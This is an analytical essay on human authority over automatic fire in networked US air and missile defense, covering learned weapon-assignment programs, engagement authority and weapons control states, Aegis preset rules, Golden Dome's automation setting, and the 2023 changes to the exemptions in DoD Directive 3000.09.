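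Launchers on a network share the shortage of interceptors. If a ship fires on remote data to protect a city, it uses missiles that its own crew may need the next day. The same happens between countries. Before the 2026 war, the United States and Israel agreed that American THAAD batteries and ships would take most of the ballistic missiles aimed at Israel, according to the Washington Post report in The Philadelphia Inquirer, *U.S. bears brunt of Israel's missile defense, Pentagon assessments show* (2026). The two governments had therefore settled much of the weapon assignment before any radar detected a missile. American forces fired more than 200 THAAD interceptors and more than 100 SM-3s and SM-6s to defend Israel, while Israel fired fewer than 100 of its Arrow interceptors and about 90 of the shorter-range David's Sling. The Pentagon said that both countries had carried the burden "equitably".

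### Programs that learn to assign weapons

Exact methods can now handle very large single volleys, so learned methods are more promising for the features of a real attack that the simple formula omits. New targets appear, guns need time to turn, and firing at one drone delays the shot at the next.

Palmas (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Decision-Level Interception Prioritization in Drone Swarm Defense*, used reinforcement learning to train a program on simulated drone attacks. In reinforcement learning, a program tries out actions and gradually shifts toward those that earn a higher reward. In the simulation, 50 drones attack an area with three protected zones and four weapons. At each step, the program receives noisy data on the drones' positions and explosive power and picks one drone for each weapon to fire at. Whenever a drone hits a zone, the program is penalized by the drone's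 explosive power times the zone's value.

After the program had trained for 80 million steps, Palmas compared it with a hand-written rule in 500 simulated attacks. The program limited average damage to 40.7 percent of the possible total, compared with 52.1 percent for the rule. It also kept the weapons locked on targets 67 percent of the time, compared with 53 percent for the rule.

The comparison probably makes the learned program look better than it is. The hand-written rule ranks drones by explosive power and distance from the zones, but not by their heading or speed. The learned program also receives the drones' recent positions, from which it can infer their motion. Palmas mentions a stronger kind of rule, based on each drone's distance to impact, but doesn't report a test against it. The simulated attackers also follow fixed paths, whereas a real enemy could study the defense and adapt.

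Palmas set the values of the three zones at 2, 5 and 10, and the program learned to protect the most valuable zone first. Palmas lists a focus on "sacrificial zones" among the behaviors that emerged without explicit programming, though the values gave the program an incentive to give up the least valuable zone.

*Generalized Intelligence for Tactical Decision-Making* (2025) applies a large language model to weapon assignment. Choosing targets and planning the interceptors' flight paths together takes too long during an attack, so practical methods separate the two. They score every pairing of interceptor and target and hold the assignment fixed until the next update. The paper's formulation still gives each target two weights, one for the threat it poses and one for its relevance to the mission, which can depend on how close it is to a defended place.

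Palmas intends the learned program to advise human operators, who would approve or change its recommendations. Reviewing them in time would be difficult at the speed of the simulated attacks. The simulation advances in steps of a tenth of a second, and the fastest drones can reach the edge of the nearest zone in just over three seconds.

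## Who may order fire, and when the order can be given in advance

A plan that matches launchers to missiles can't be carried out until someone with the right to order fire approves it, during the attack or beforehand. In the US military, every unit commander has that right in self-defense. The right to fire in defense of a wider area belongs to a more senior commander, who can delegate it.

### Self-defense and engagement authority

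The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Countering Air and Missile Threats* (2017) sets out the US military's rules on who may order fire and when. A newer edition appeared in April 2023, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Summary of Key Changes for AFDP 3-01, Counterair Operations*, so some details may have changed. Under the 2017 edition, unit commanders always keep the right and obligation to defend their units against a hostile act or demonstrated hostile intent. They don't need permission first, but they may use only the force needed for a decisive response.

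Self-defense can cover more than the unit itself. The Joint Chiefs include other US forces nearby and anyone else named in the mission's rules of engagement, the orders that govern when forces may shoot. The US Air Force says more cautiously that self-defense "may or may not extend to defense of others", depending on the unit's instructions. A ship that destroys a missile aimed at its neighbor may therefore be acting in self-defense, but one that uses a distant radar to protect a city 200 kilometres away normally isn't. Officials could make the second case count as self-defense by naming the city in the rules, but the target would be no easier to identify.

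To defend an area, a unit needs engagement authority, which is a named commander's right to order fire at a target. The joint force commander, who runs the whole operation, holds this authority first and normally delegates it to an area air defense commander, who usually comes from the service that brings the most air and missile defense forces. The area air defense commander writes the theater's air defense plan and can delegate engagement authority to regional and sector commanders, or as far down as a single battery.

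Two other kinds of authority come before the order to fire. An officer with identification authority may label an unknown track as friendly or hostile. An officer with commit authority may prepare an engagement, for example by sending a fighter toward an aircraft or telling a battery to track it, but may not order the shot. The Joint Chiefs explain that a commander can delegate the authority to commit and keep the authority to engage, so that a junior unit doesn't escalate a conflict by accident.

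Who can authorize fire also depends on the target. In the Joint Chiefs' example, short-range units decide whether to fire at cruise missiles and drones, and missile batteries decide whether to fire at ballistic missiles. The decision to fire at an enemy aircraft normally stays with the sector commander or someone higher. This makes sense because a ballistic missile arrives quickly and is hard to mistake for anything else, while an aircraft may turn out to be friendly or carrying passengers.

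### Weapons free, tight and hold

The area air defense commander also sets a weapons control state, which determines how much evidence units need before they fire. Different states can apply to different weapons, areas and kinds of target at the same time.

| State | Object identified as hostile | Unidentified object | Missile directly threatening the unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons free | May fire | May fire | May fire |
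| Weapons tight (normal) | May fire | May not fire | May fire |
| Weapons hold | Only on a higher commander's order | Only on a higher commander's order | May fire |

Under weapons tight, a unit may fire only if someone has established that the object is hostile, while under weapons free it may fire unless someone has established that the object is friendly. The difference matters most to a friendly pilot whose transponder has failed, because the pilot is more likely to be fired on under weapons free.

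The sample rule for the Ship Self-Defense System lets the ship automatically launch missiles at an object that the crew has classed only as "unknown". Under weapons tight, only the right of self-defense would permit that. To use the same rule to protect other places, officers would need weapons free for all the airspace it covered, and every friendly aircraft there would depend on a working identification system.

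Commanders sometimes accept the risk of hitting friendly aircraft. The Joint Chiefs of Staff give the example of a mass attack by aircraft and cruise missiles that may carry nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. A commander might then act on weaker identification because a single missile that gets through could do so much damage.

After the order "cease engagement", units stop the firing sequence, but missiles already in flight may continue to the target. "Hold fire" is the emergency order, and it requires units to stop those missiles too if they have the technical means.

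### Central plans and lost contact

The Joint Chiefs recommend central planning with local execution because no single commander can direct every action of a large force in a fast battle. The area air defense commander decides the plan, the zones and the rules, and local commanders apply them to individual tracks.

A ground battery's freedom to fire depends on its mode of control. Under centralized control, the battery must ask a higher headquarters for permission to fire at each track. Under decentralized control, the battery decides for itself within the rules, and the headquarters monitors it and intervenes to protect friendly aircraft or to keep two units from shooting at the same target. The two arrangements resemble consent and veto, except that people are supervising other people instead of software.

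If a battery loses all voice, data and text contact with its headquarters, its commander takes full responsibility for firing. Doctrine calls this "autonomous operations", although people are still in charge. The commander must still follow the rules of engagement, the last weapons control state and any other orders already received.

The last orders a battery received before losing contact may be out of date. Suppose a battery under weapons free loses contact with headquarters during a raid. If friendly jets return through its sector an hour later, the battery may still fire at any it can't identify, even if headquarters has since ordered weapons tight.

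On a network, losing contact can also mean losing track of the target. A Patriot battery with its own radar can keep fighting. The Army's IFPC launcher has no radar, so if it loses its link to the Sentinel radar, its crew may have the authority to fire but no way to locate a target.

### How an Aegis crew writes a preset rule

A preset rule is a condition, written before the fight, under which the system may fire without further approval. The Joint Chiefs consider preplanned responses especially important against ballistic missiles because there is so little time to respond. They tell planners to set conditions for "automatic permissions".

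On Aegis ships, preset rules take the form of doctrine statements. The Navy's specification for combat system manuals, *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, describes how crews enter doctrine by hand to adjust and select the system's automatic reactions. Some reactions are harmless, such as an alert to an operator. A statement that permits automatic fire might, in an invented example, apply to any object that

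- is within 30 kilometres of the ship
- is flying below 300 metres
- is moving faster than 200 metres per second
- is on a course that will pass within 2 kilometres of the ship
- has given no valid friendly reply to the coded IFF challenge.

An airliner at 10,000 metres fails the second condition. A propeller drone at 50 metres per second fails the third, so the crew must handle it manually. A friendly fighter with a broken transponder, approaching low at 250 metres per second, could meet all five conditions.

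The crew could reduce that danger by requiring a course that passes within 500 metres of the ship. But at a range of 30 kilometres, a turn of one degree moves the predicted closest approach by about 520 metres. A weaving missile might then alternately meet and fail the requirement until it was much closer, and the crew would lose some of the time they wanted to save.

The same statement can have different effects in different modes. In manual mode, operators order each engagement. In semiautomatic mode, the computers do more of the preparation, but a person still decides whether to fire. In Auto-Special mode, the ship fires at any track that meets an active statement for automatic fire unless someone stops it.

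Launching a missile takes more than a mode and a statement. Scharre's *Army of None* (2018) describes a fire inhibit switch, or FIS, that operators turn with a key. When the key is at red, the ship can't fire, so the crew can test a statement on real air traffic to see which aircraft it would have selected. Turning the key to green makes the weapons live. Operators can also cut power to the launchers through separate hardware. According to the Navy training slides *Battle Group Operations*, a ship in one of the lower weapon postures can't fire anything until operators move the system into a more tactical mode.

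The captain is responsible for the ship's weapons and decides which statements the crew may use. The tactical action officer, who runs the combat information center for the captain, can activate the permitted statements. The captain can rely on the right of self-defense to protect the ship, but also needs engagement authority from the area air defense commander for a statement that protects a port or another country's city.

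The Navy's experience with Auto-Special comes from ships with crews aboard. Scharre asked Captain Galluch, who had thirty years in the Navy, about setting an Aegis ship to Auto-Special, turning the key to green and having everyone leave. The captain had answered every other question in the four-hour interview immediately, but he hesitated at this one. He then said the Navy would have to "build a little, test a little", and predicted that early on there would be an accident like that of the *Vincennes*.

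### Is the rule a decision about this target?

Suppose the captain approves the five conditions at noon, and at 6 p.m. the ship fires at an object that meets them. People can dispute whether a person decided to shoot at that object.

On one view, a captain who writes a firing rule in advance has made the decision to fire, much as an officer who gives a sentry standing orders is responsible for what the sentry does under them. Deptula, a retired Air Force general, argues in *An Operational Perspective on the Ethics of the Use of Autonomous Weapons* that people write the algorithms and can deliberately design the right level of human control into a weapon. He adds that software doesn't suffer from fatigue, hunger or stress. A captain writing a rule in advance can also consult a lawyer, test the rule with the key on red and change it, while an operator with ten seconds to decide can do none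 of these things.

The research organization CNA (2018) supports a similar conclusion for a different reason. It recommends that governments negotiating over autonomous weapons focus less on processes such as human control and more on reducing mistaken engagements. If a well-tested rule leads to fewer mistaken engagements than a tired operator does, the rule may be the better way for people to exercise control.

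The other answer is no, because at noon the captain knew nothing about this particular object. If it is the friendly fighter with the broken transponder, the captain merely failed to foresee it, and nobody judged that the ship should shoot it down. Someone on watch at six might remember that a damaged jet was due back, and none of the five conditions covers that.

In *Army of None*, Scharre stresses this human ability to depart from a rigid rule. A person who misjudges one aircraft may judge the next correctly, whereas an automatic system will repeat its mistake with every object that meets the same conditions. Scharre therefore thinks a comparison of machines and people should consider how much damage a failure could do, as well as how often each makes errors.

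The captain has arguably decided about a class of objects in a certain place and period. Whether that decision reasonably covers the object at six o'clock depends on how much has changed since noon. A change in traffic alone can make a big difference.

Suppose a rule selects 95 percent of attacking missiles and, by mistake, 1 percent of friendly flights. On a night with 20 missiles and 50 friendly flights, it selects an average of 19 missiles and 0.5 friendly aircraft, so about 97 percent of the objects it selects are hostile. The next night there are again 50 friendly flights, but only a 10 percent chance of a single missile. With the same error rates, the rule selects an average of 0.095 missiles and 0.5 friendly aircraft, so only about 16 percent of the objects it selects are hostile.

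A sensible rule therefore needs an expiry time as well as an area, and someone responsible for switching it off. US weapons policy requires clear procedures for operators to activate and deactivate a system's functions, as Scharre (2023) notes in an annotated copy of the policy.

The captain also depends on decisions engineers made years earlier, because he can use only the conditions the software offers. If it has no way to require that the ship's own radar can see the target, he can't exclude remote tracks from the rule. ARI makes the general point that once the military fields a weapon, the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed.

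### Forty threats in four minutes

Large attacks make it hard for a person to approve every shot. If 40 threats will arrive within 240 seconds and one operator needs 10 seconds to approve each engagement, the operator can approve engagements against only 24 of them in time.

Suppose one of the 40 tracks is really a friendly aircraft, and the operator examines the tracks in random order and never misjudges one. Suppose also that the system has enough interceptors and, under veto, waits until the end to fire at tracks the operator hasn't examined.

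| Arrangement | Tracks the operator examines | Average number of missiles nobody fires at | Chance of firing at the friendly aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent for every shot | 24 | 15.6 | 0 |
| Veto | 24 | 0 | 40 percent |
| Preset rule for 30 tracks, consent for 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 if it is among the 10, but certain if it meets the rule |

The operator works equally hard under consent and veto. If nobody looks at a track, the defenders shoot at it under veto but not under consent.

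The preset rule looks best in this example, if it is well written. If it covers only objects that are almost certainly missiles, the operator can spend up to 24 seconds, instead of 10, on each of the ten doubtful tracks. But a badly written rule removes the friendly aircraft from the operator's view.

Adding operators, like automation, could make up the missing 160 seconds. Two operators could approve everything in 200 seconds if they divided the tracks evenly and didn't need the same superior's permission. Dividing the region into four sectors with ten threats each would reduce the work to 100 seconds per operator. But if 30 of the missiles came through one sector, its operator would need 300 seconds and again run out of time.

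The operator could also approve tracks in groups. Eight groups of five would take 80 seconds at the same pace, but each approval would cover five objects, one of which might not belong with the others. Alternatively, the operator could spend six seconds on each track, which would just fit all 40 approvals into 240 seconds but leave no time to investigate anything odd. The system would still be in consent mode, but the operator's consent would be a much weaker check.

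Earlier detection is a better remedy where it is possible. A missile flying at 250 metres per second covers 40 kilometres in 160 seconds, so detecting the attack 40 kilometres farther out gives one operator enough time for all 40 decisions. A network can often provide that extra warning, but the attacker can respond by sending more missiles. One operator would need 800 seconds to handle 80 threats, and at some point the defenders run out of places to put radars.

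### Golden Dome and the automation setting

Golden Dome, the planned US missile defense system, raises the same problem on a national scale. The design includes interceptors in orbit, and the Space Force has signed agreements worth up to $3.2 billion with 12 companies to build prototypes by 2028, according to Gopalaswamy and Dant. In August 2026 the program's leader warned that there would be no Golden Dome unless Congress made the funding a priority (Novelly, 2026, *‘There is no Golden Dome’ unless Congress prioritizes funding, general warns*).

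General Michael Guetlein, who manages the program, said at an Air and Space Forces Association conference on September 14, 2026, that its command and control could be "100% human-in-the-loop" in peacetime and could shift toward "more and more automation" as the threat accelerated. Gopalaswamy and Dant quote these phrases in their article of October 26. Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Czar Sees AI Role To Speed Up Decision-Making*, from September, reports more generally that senior military leaders see a key role for artificial intelligence in the system. The phrases quoted from Guetlein describe what the system can do, but they don't show that anyone has decided when it should fire automatically.

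The case for automation is strong for interceptors in orbit. They can reach a missile only while its motor is burning, usually three to five minutes for an intercontinental missile, and only if they are close enough. Gopalaswamy and Dant expect a large attack to involve hundreds of launches and think a person would have no time to decide on each shot.

In current US homeland defense, by contrast, the authority to fire the long-range interceptors based in Alaska and California starts with the president. These interceptors hit warheads in the middle of a flight that lasts about half an hour, which leaves some time for consultation. For interceptors in orbit, a president would probably have to delegate the authority or approve the rules beforehand.

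Gopalaswamy and Dant support Golden Dome, but they object that Guetlein has described a slider without saying who moves it. Someone has to decide whether the threat has accelerated and which engagements the system may then carry out on its own. They also ask what happens if a track could be either a launch or debris, or if an enemy learns what moves the slider.

If the choice between automatic fire and human approval depends on the number of incoming tracks, an enemy could launch cheap decoys to trigger automatic fire and make the system waste interceptors. Or he could keep a real attack just below the threshold, so that people still had to approve every shot. A sensor fault that produced two hundred false tracks would look like a massive attack and switch the system to automatic when a human check was most needed. At the least, the decision to switch should rest on evidence that doesn't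 come from the same tracks.

Gopalaswamy and Dant cite Israel's Home Front Command as a model. There, a radar detection can trigger a public warning within seconds under rules that people wrote and rehearsed in advance. The comparison supports their argument for preparation, but it is less persuasive as a precedent for automatic fire, because a false warning sends people to a shelter, while a mistaken launch from orbit could destroy another country's space rocket.

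Aviation Week's *Wider Roles Eyed For Golden Dome Command And Control* reported in August 2026 that American forces overseas might eventually use the same command system. Officials would then need to decide again who controls the setting, because a regional commander doesn't need the president's permission to fire at a missile.

### When nobody has the authority to act

Restricting authority also has drawbacks, even when there is plenty of time. In December 2023, drones flew over Joint Base Langley-Eustis in Virginia on 17 consecutive nights. The base detected them but couldn't determine their purpose, and in Gopalaswamy and Dant's reading, no one had the authority to act.

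Faster software would not have solved that problem, because the officials had more than two weeks to act. The right of self-defense requires a hostile act or demonstrated hostile intent, and a drone that only flies overhead may show neither. Firing over a populated part of Virginia would also have endangered people on the ground. The base lacked an advance decision about who could stop such a drone and by what means.

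The Pentagon has since tried to hold officials accountable for delay. On September 28, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered those who review counter-drone requests to treat any delay as an operational risk, according to *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026). The memo targeted delays in safety reviews and in permission to use radio frequencies. It also called for a single process to approve tested systems for use on military networks in days or weeks instead of months.

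In a corrected version of his counter-drone guidance, dated November 5, Hegseth required officials to record any delay or denial of a request to use counter-drone equipment as a "risk of inaction" and report it to Joint Interagency Task Force 401, which coordinates the Pentagon's counter-drone work (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). He wrote that "self-imposed restrictions" would not delay the defense against drones.

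Recording delays is reasonable, because the harm from a refusal is otherwise easy to overlook. But the requirement, as Vincent describes it, covers delays and denials, not approvals that later cause an accident. An official who is unsure whether a jammer would disrupt a nearby airport has a new reason to approve it. The safety and legal reviews remain, so the effect will depend on how much they still influence the decision.

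The order covers permission to buy, field and use equipment, not the decision to fire at a particular drone. The order might get a jammer or an interceptor to a base like Langley sooner, but the base's commander would still need to know when he may use the equipment.

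## What weapons policy says about networked automatic defense

Directive 3000.09 requires three senior officials to review some autonomous weapons as part of the Pentagon's process for developing and fielding them. Supervised weapons that defend a crewed ship or a staffed base against a sudden or very large attack are exempt from this review. In 2023, the Pentagon extended the exemption to networked defense, which can include a launcher some distance from the base it protects.

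### The exemption in 2012 and 2023

The table compares the exemption the Department of Defense issued in November 2012 with the version it issued in January 2023.

| Subject | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Supervision | "Human-supervised" | "Operator-supervised" |
| Targets | Anything except people | "Materiel targets" |
| Purpose | "Local defense" | "Local defense" |
| Kind of attack | "Time-critical or saturation attacks" | "Time-critical or saturation attacks" |
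| Bases | "Static defense of manned installations" | Static defense of installations with personnel, including networked defense by a weapon located elsewhere |
| Crewed ships, aircraft and vehicles | "Onboard defense of manned platforms" | "Onboard and/or networked defense of platforms with onboard personnel" |
| Uncrewed vehicles and vessels | No exemption | Exempt, with no mention of "local" or of the kind of attack |

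The first two changes make little practical difference. Scharre (2023) explains in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* that an operator is a person and "materiel" is the US military's term for equipment. Materiel includes aircraft and vehicles as well as missiles, so a fighter counts as a materiel target even when it has a crew.

The change for crewed ships matters more. Under the 2012 wording, the exemption covered a weapon only if it was aboard the ship it defended, so a destroyer's automatic mode for shooting down missiles aimed at a carrier would not have qualified. Since 2023, that use can qualify as networked defense.

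The 2012 wording didn't specify where a weapon defending a base had to be. Scharre, who led the group that drafted the wording, interprets it to mean that people had to be beside the weapon so they could shut it down by hand if it malfunctioned. The 2023 text explicitly allows the weapon to be away from the installation. A remote launcher may still have its own crew, but the exemption doesn't require one.

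The exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles and vessels is new and more loosely worded than the others. Scharre points out that the Pentagon could now put a supervised weapon such as Aegis on an uncrewed ship without special approval.

### What an exempt weapon must still do

The directive requires that an exempt weapon that selects its own targets be supervised. It defines a supervised weapon as one designed to let operators step in and stop an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". The definition doesn't specify where the operator sits or how much damage is unacceptable.

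On a network, supervision depends on the connection between the operator and the launcher. If an enemy jams that connection, the launcher remains under control only if it stops firing. The 2012 directive's rule for lost communications covered only semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms, which were not to start choosing new targets by themselves. The 2023 version dropped that rule but kept a more general one, which requires a weapon that can't finish an engagement within the intended limits to stop or get further input from the operator.

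The attack must also be time-critical or a saturation attack, meaning one large enough to overwhelm the defense. The glossary defines neither term. A single fast missile can qualify because it leaves so little time, and so can forty slow drones because of their number, even if a distant radar detected them half an hour earlier. The exemption can therefore still cover a network that gives its operators more warning, if the raid is large.

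None of these conditions applies if an operator selects the targets, because semi-autonomous weapons have a separate exemption with no limit on distance. The operator may select a "specific target group", such as a particular flight of enemy aircraft, but not a general class of targets, such as one model of aircraft. If an Aegis captain authorizes a preset rule to fire at anything low, fast and approaching, the rule covers a class, so US policy treats a ship that fires under it as an autonomous weapon. The weapon is semi-autonomous if an operator looks at five tracks on a screen and approves all five, even if the launcher is in another country.

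### What the exemption waives

An autonomous weapon without an exemption needs approval before formal development and again before fielding. The Under Secretary of Defense for Policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both decisions. The under secretary for research joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition joins them for the second.

Exempt weapons do not need these two decisions, but the other rules still apply. The military must test them realistically, review their legality and train their operators. Commanders must follow the law of war and the rules of engagement. The design must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and engagements must stay within the time and area that commanders and operators intend.

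The extra review would still be useful for a networked weapon. Before development, the three officials have to verify that the weapon's design and planned use account for risks to anything that isn't a target. Before fielding, they check that someone is monitoring for changes in the environment, the data inputs or the way the weapon is used that could cause failures. A launcher that depends on other units' radars has more data inputs that can change. The military service that owns an exempt weapon must still monitor it, but no senior official from outside the service has to confirm that it does.

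Horowitz (2025), whose Pentagon office rewrote the directive, describes human judgment in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* as an informed human decision before the use of force. This doesn't require a person to approve every shot. Horowitz gives the example of Phalanx, where commanders authorize the gun's use and an operator switches it to automatic. A defense official nevertheless told NOTUS in 2026 that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop" (*The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*). Horowitz is right that the directive doesn't require this. The phrase doesn't appear in it, and the exemption for supervised weapons would make little sense if a person had to approve each target.

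The Deputy Secretary of Defense may waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. The 2012 version of the policy didn't allow a waiver of the legal review. The waiver paragraph in the 2023 version omits that exception, but another paragraph still requires a legal review of every autonomous weapon.

### Five, 80 and 800 kilometres

The 2023 directive gives no distance for "local defense", and neither version defines the term. Suppose a supervised launcher fires automatically to protect an air base, using data from other units' radars. The attacking missiles pass over the launcher on their way to the base. A cruise missile flies at 250 metres per second, a ballistic missile covers 2,500 metres of ground per second, and a technician drives from the base to the launcher at 60 kilometres per hour.

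| Distance from launcher to base | Cruise missile reaches the base after | Ballistic missile reaches the base after | Technician reaches the launcher after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 km | 20 seconds | 2 seconds | 5 minutes |
| 80 km | 5 minutes 20 seconds | 32 seconds | 1 hour 20 minutes |
| 800 km | 53 minutes | 5 minutes 20 seconds | 13 hours 20 minutes |

At 5 kilometres, the defense is local on any sensible reading. The 2023 wording clearly covers it, and the 2012 wording arguably did too, at least if the launcher had a crew.

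It is unclear whether a launcher 80 kilometres from the base counts as local defense. The Pentagon clearly meant to include some launchers that are not at the base, and a long-range interceptor can cover that distance. But there may be towns, a civilian airport and several air routes in between, and if an uncrewed launcher malfunctions, nobody from the base can reach it in time. It would be reasonable to call the defense local across empty sea but not across crowded airspace, though the directive doesn't draw that distinction.

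Few people would call a launcher 800 kilometres away "local", and it might be in another country. A single cruise missile would hardly be time-critical for the base, which has 53 minutes to respond, but the launcher might have only a minute or two before the missile flew out of range. A ballistic missile would still be urgent for both the base and the launcher.

The directive is better read as requiring the senior review for the most distant launcher, 800 kilometres away. A program office could argue that "local" describes the place defended and not the launcher's position, which would exempt even that launcher. But every installation is a particular place, so "local" would then add nothing to the phrase about defending installations. However, the directive's flow chart for deciding whether a weapon needs review omits "local" from its question about defensive weapons, so an official who relied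 on the chart alone could exempt all three launchers.

The answer also depends on what the launcher protects. If it defended an uncrewed radar ship, it would qualify at all three distances, because the exemption for that case doesn't require local defense. If it defended a city, it might need the review even from 5 kilometres away, because the local defense exemption covers installations and platforms, and a city is not obviously either.

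A single network could also control launchers across a very large area, even if each launcher qualified as a local defense. If launchers may protect any base within 80 kilometres, each base can have launchers anywhere in a circle of about 20,000 square kilometres. Twenty bases whose circles don't overlap would cover about 400,000 square kilometres, more than the area of Germany.

The officials who develop and buy a weapon must document why it is exempt. A working group from across the department can advise them on request. The commanders of US forces in each region must then make sure that nobody uses the weapon outside the exemption without specific approval. If a battery fielded for local defense joins a network that protects a whole region, the regional commander therefore has to decide whether its new use still counts as local defense. Connecting an exempt weapon to another unit's radar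 doesn't by itself require a senior review, as long as the intended use stays within the exemption.

### Clarification or expansion?

A defense official called the new version of the directive "a clarification, not a major change" on the day it appeared (Garamone, 2023, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*). Kahn (2023) largely agrees in *Decoding the Defense Department's Updated Directive on Autonomous Weapons*, writing that many people inside and outside the Pentagon had mistaken the directive for a ban, and that the new version makes clearer which weapons need the extra review.

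That is a fair description of the directive as a whole, but it understates the change to this exemption. Nobody could have read "onboard defense" to include a weapon on another ship. Scharre calls the new wording about bases an expansion of the weapons that the policy permits.

Horowitz defends the exemption by arguing that automatic defenses for bases and ships have existed for decades and that the ordinary reviews are enough to make them safe. The argument is strong for Phalanx, which has been used at sea for a long time. It is weaker for a launcher that depends on a network, because there is much less experience with automatic fire based on remote data, and testers have not finished evaluating either CEC on the newest Aegis ships or IBCS.

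Human Rights Watch agrees that the 2023 version didn't radically change the policy, but counts this as a fault. It objects that the directive still doesn't explain what an "appropriate" level of human judgment is or who decides. It also criticizes the new testing standard, which requires "sufficient confidence" that weapons work as intended, where the old one required testing to "ensure" that they do. But it welcomes the new requirement that weapons stay within an intended geographic area as well as an intended time.

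Human Rights Watch doesn't discuss the networked wording in its criticism. It mistakenly describes the exemption as one for semi-autonomous weapons, and concedes that such an exemption "may be legitimate" because the targets are objects. It is more concerned that the Pentagon may still approve autonomous weapons that target people.

Its complaint about secrecy does bear on networked defense. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had yet needed the senior review. Human Rights Watch asked again in 2023, and an official declined to discuss individual weapons. The department has remained "largely unforthcoming" about how it applies the directive, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). Outsiders therefore can't tell whether officials have ever treated a launcher 80 kilometres from a base as local, or sent such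 a launcher to senior review because they decided it wasn't local.

### The order to rewrite the directive

In June 2026, President Trump ordered an update to Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by September 3. The order, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), also requires a yearly review of the directive. The new version must ensure "deliberate adoption" of AI systems that respect the chain of command and fit the memorandum's wider policy of faster adoption. The memorandum doesn't mention local or networked defense, so the Pentagon could comply without changing the exemption.

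Searches in early December 2026 found no version newer than that of January 2023 and no report on whether the Pentagon had met the deadline, though it may have issued a new text without publicity. The Pentagon has meanwhile kept reorganizing its forces around autonomous weapons. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reported on December 2 that officials had set deadlines for a new command that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had proposed two months earlier.

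Some members of Congress worry about what a quick rewrite might remove. In a letter to Hegseth, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked how the Pentagon would reduce the risks if the new version shortened testing or limited commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgment. NOTUS reports that Horowitz was less concerned because he trusts the military to want reliable weapons, but he also said Congress could usefully write the central role of human judgment into law.

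The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reported in July that a Senate committee had approved rules for AI and autonomous weapons. According to NOTUS, the Senate's defense bill would turn some of the directive's testing rules for fully autonomous weapons into law and require the Pentagon to report incidents to Congress. It would also forbid the military to plan attacks with AI without appropriate human judgment, though it doesn't define that standard any more precisely than the directive does. Incident reports would be especially useful for networked defense because there is so little public evidence about how often automatic modes select the wrong target.

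### When the network selects the target

The exemption assumes that officials can identify and locate "the autonomous weapon system", which can be difficult in a network. A Sentinel radar may detect the missile, software in an operations center may choose the launcher, and the launcher may only fire. Officials could treat the launcher as the weapon system, although it doesn't select the target. If they include the whole network, some parts may be beside the base and others hundreds of kilometres away.

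CSIS argues that people still apply the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon mainly to the drone or missile that does the damage, although the software directing it may make the decision to strike. It proposes defining an autonomous weapon as any agent that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, including software that commands other weapons. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* similarly warns that autonomy may in future lie in a mesh of connected platforms, which would strain rules written for a single weapon system.

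The existing definition may already be broad enough. It is based on what a system does, and the Pentagon's dictionary defines a weapon system as weapons together with all the equipment and people they need to be self-sufficient. For a launcher without its own radar, that would include the distant radar and the operations center. But officials could read the definition more narrowly and treat the radar as an unarmed platform and the command software as something other than a weapon, both of which the directive excludes. Naming the software explicitly, as CSIS suggests, would rule out that reading.

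CSIS probably goes too far when it adds that the directive should cover any agent whose actions can lead to a kill. Tracking software, route planners and programs that schedule ammunition deliveries might qualify. Reviewers who had to cover them all would have less time for the software that decides when to fire.

Even if the Pentagon adopted a better definition that treated an air defense network as a single autonomous weapon, the network could still be exempt from the senior review as long as its purpose was local defense and it met the other conditions.

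The policy has a related gap in how it treats software updates. Once senior officials have approved an autonomous weapon, a substantial change to its algorithms, targets or mission can require a new review. That rule doesn't cover a network that was exempt from the start, because it never needed that approval. Engineers could replace the software that assigns launchers to targets, perhaps with a learned program, and the network would remain exempt if its intended use stayed the same. They would have to test the new software, but the three officials would not have to review it.

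### Limits on time, area and scale

International proposals would place more direct limits on how a weapon may be used. In 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which works to uphold the law of war, recommended banning autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects nobody can adequately predict. It would allow others but restrict their targets and the duration, area and scale of their use. It also suggested allowing them only where no civilians are present, and requiring effective supervision and timely deactivation.

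The effects of time and area are easy to underestimate because they multiply. Suppose a preset rule wrongly selects one friendly flight in 100,000, and 50 friendly flights a day pass near each base. If the rule is active for six hours at one base, it would wrongly select about 0.0001 friendly flights on average. If a network applies it at 20 bases for 30 days, the average rises to 0.3, because 30,000 flights, 2,400 times as many, are exposed to the same error rate. A limit on scale, such as a maximum number of automatic shots before a person must reauthorize the system, wouldn't prevent the first mistake but could prevent a long series of them.

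The US directive covers two of these three limits but sets no general limit on the number of engagements. Scharre concludes from the 2023 text that the Pentagon can't field autonomous weapons that are unlimited in time or geography. But those limits depend on what commanders and operators intend, so a weapon meant to operate for a month across an entire country could satisfy the directive. The ICRC's suggestion about civilians would be much harder for a regional defense to meet, because airliners normally share the sky with military aircraft and people live below.

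Support for a treaty has grown, but governments disagree about what it should contain. Human Rights Watch counted more than 70 countries in favor of new binding rules in 2023, while the United States preferred voluntary commitments. The United Nations set 2026 as its target for concluding a treaty that would prohibit fully autonomous weapons. Just Security attributes the lack of progress partly to disagreement over definitions.

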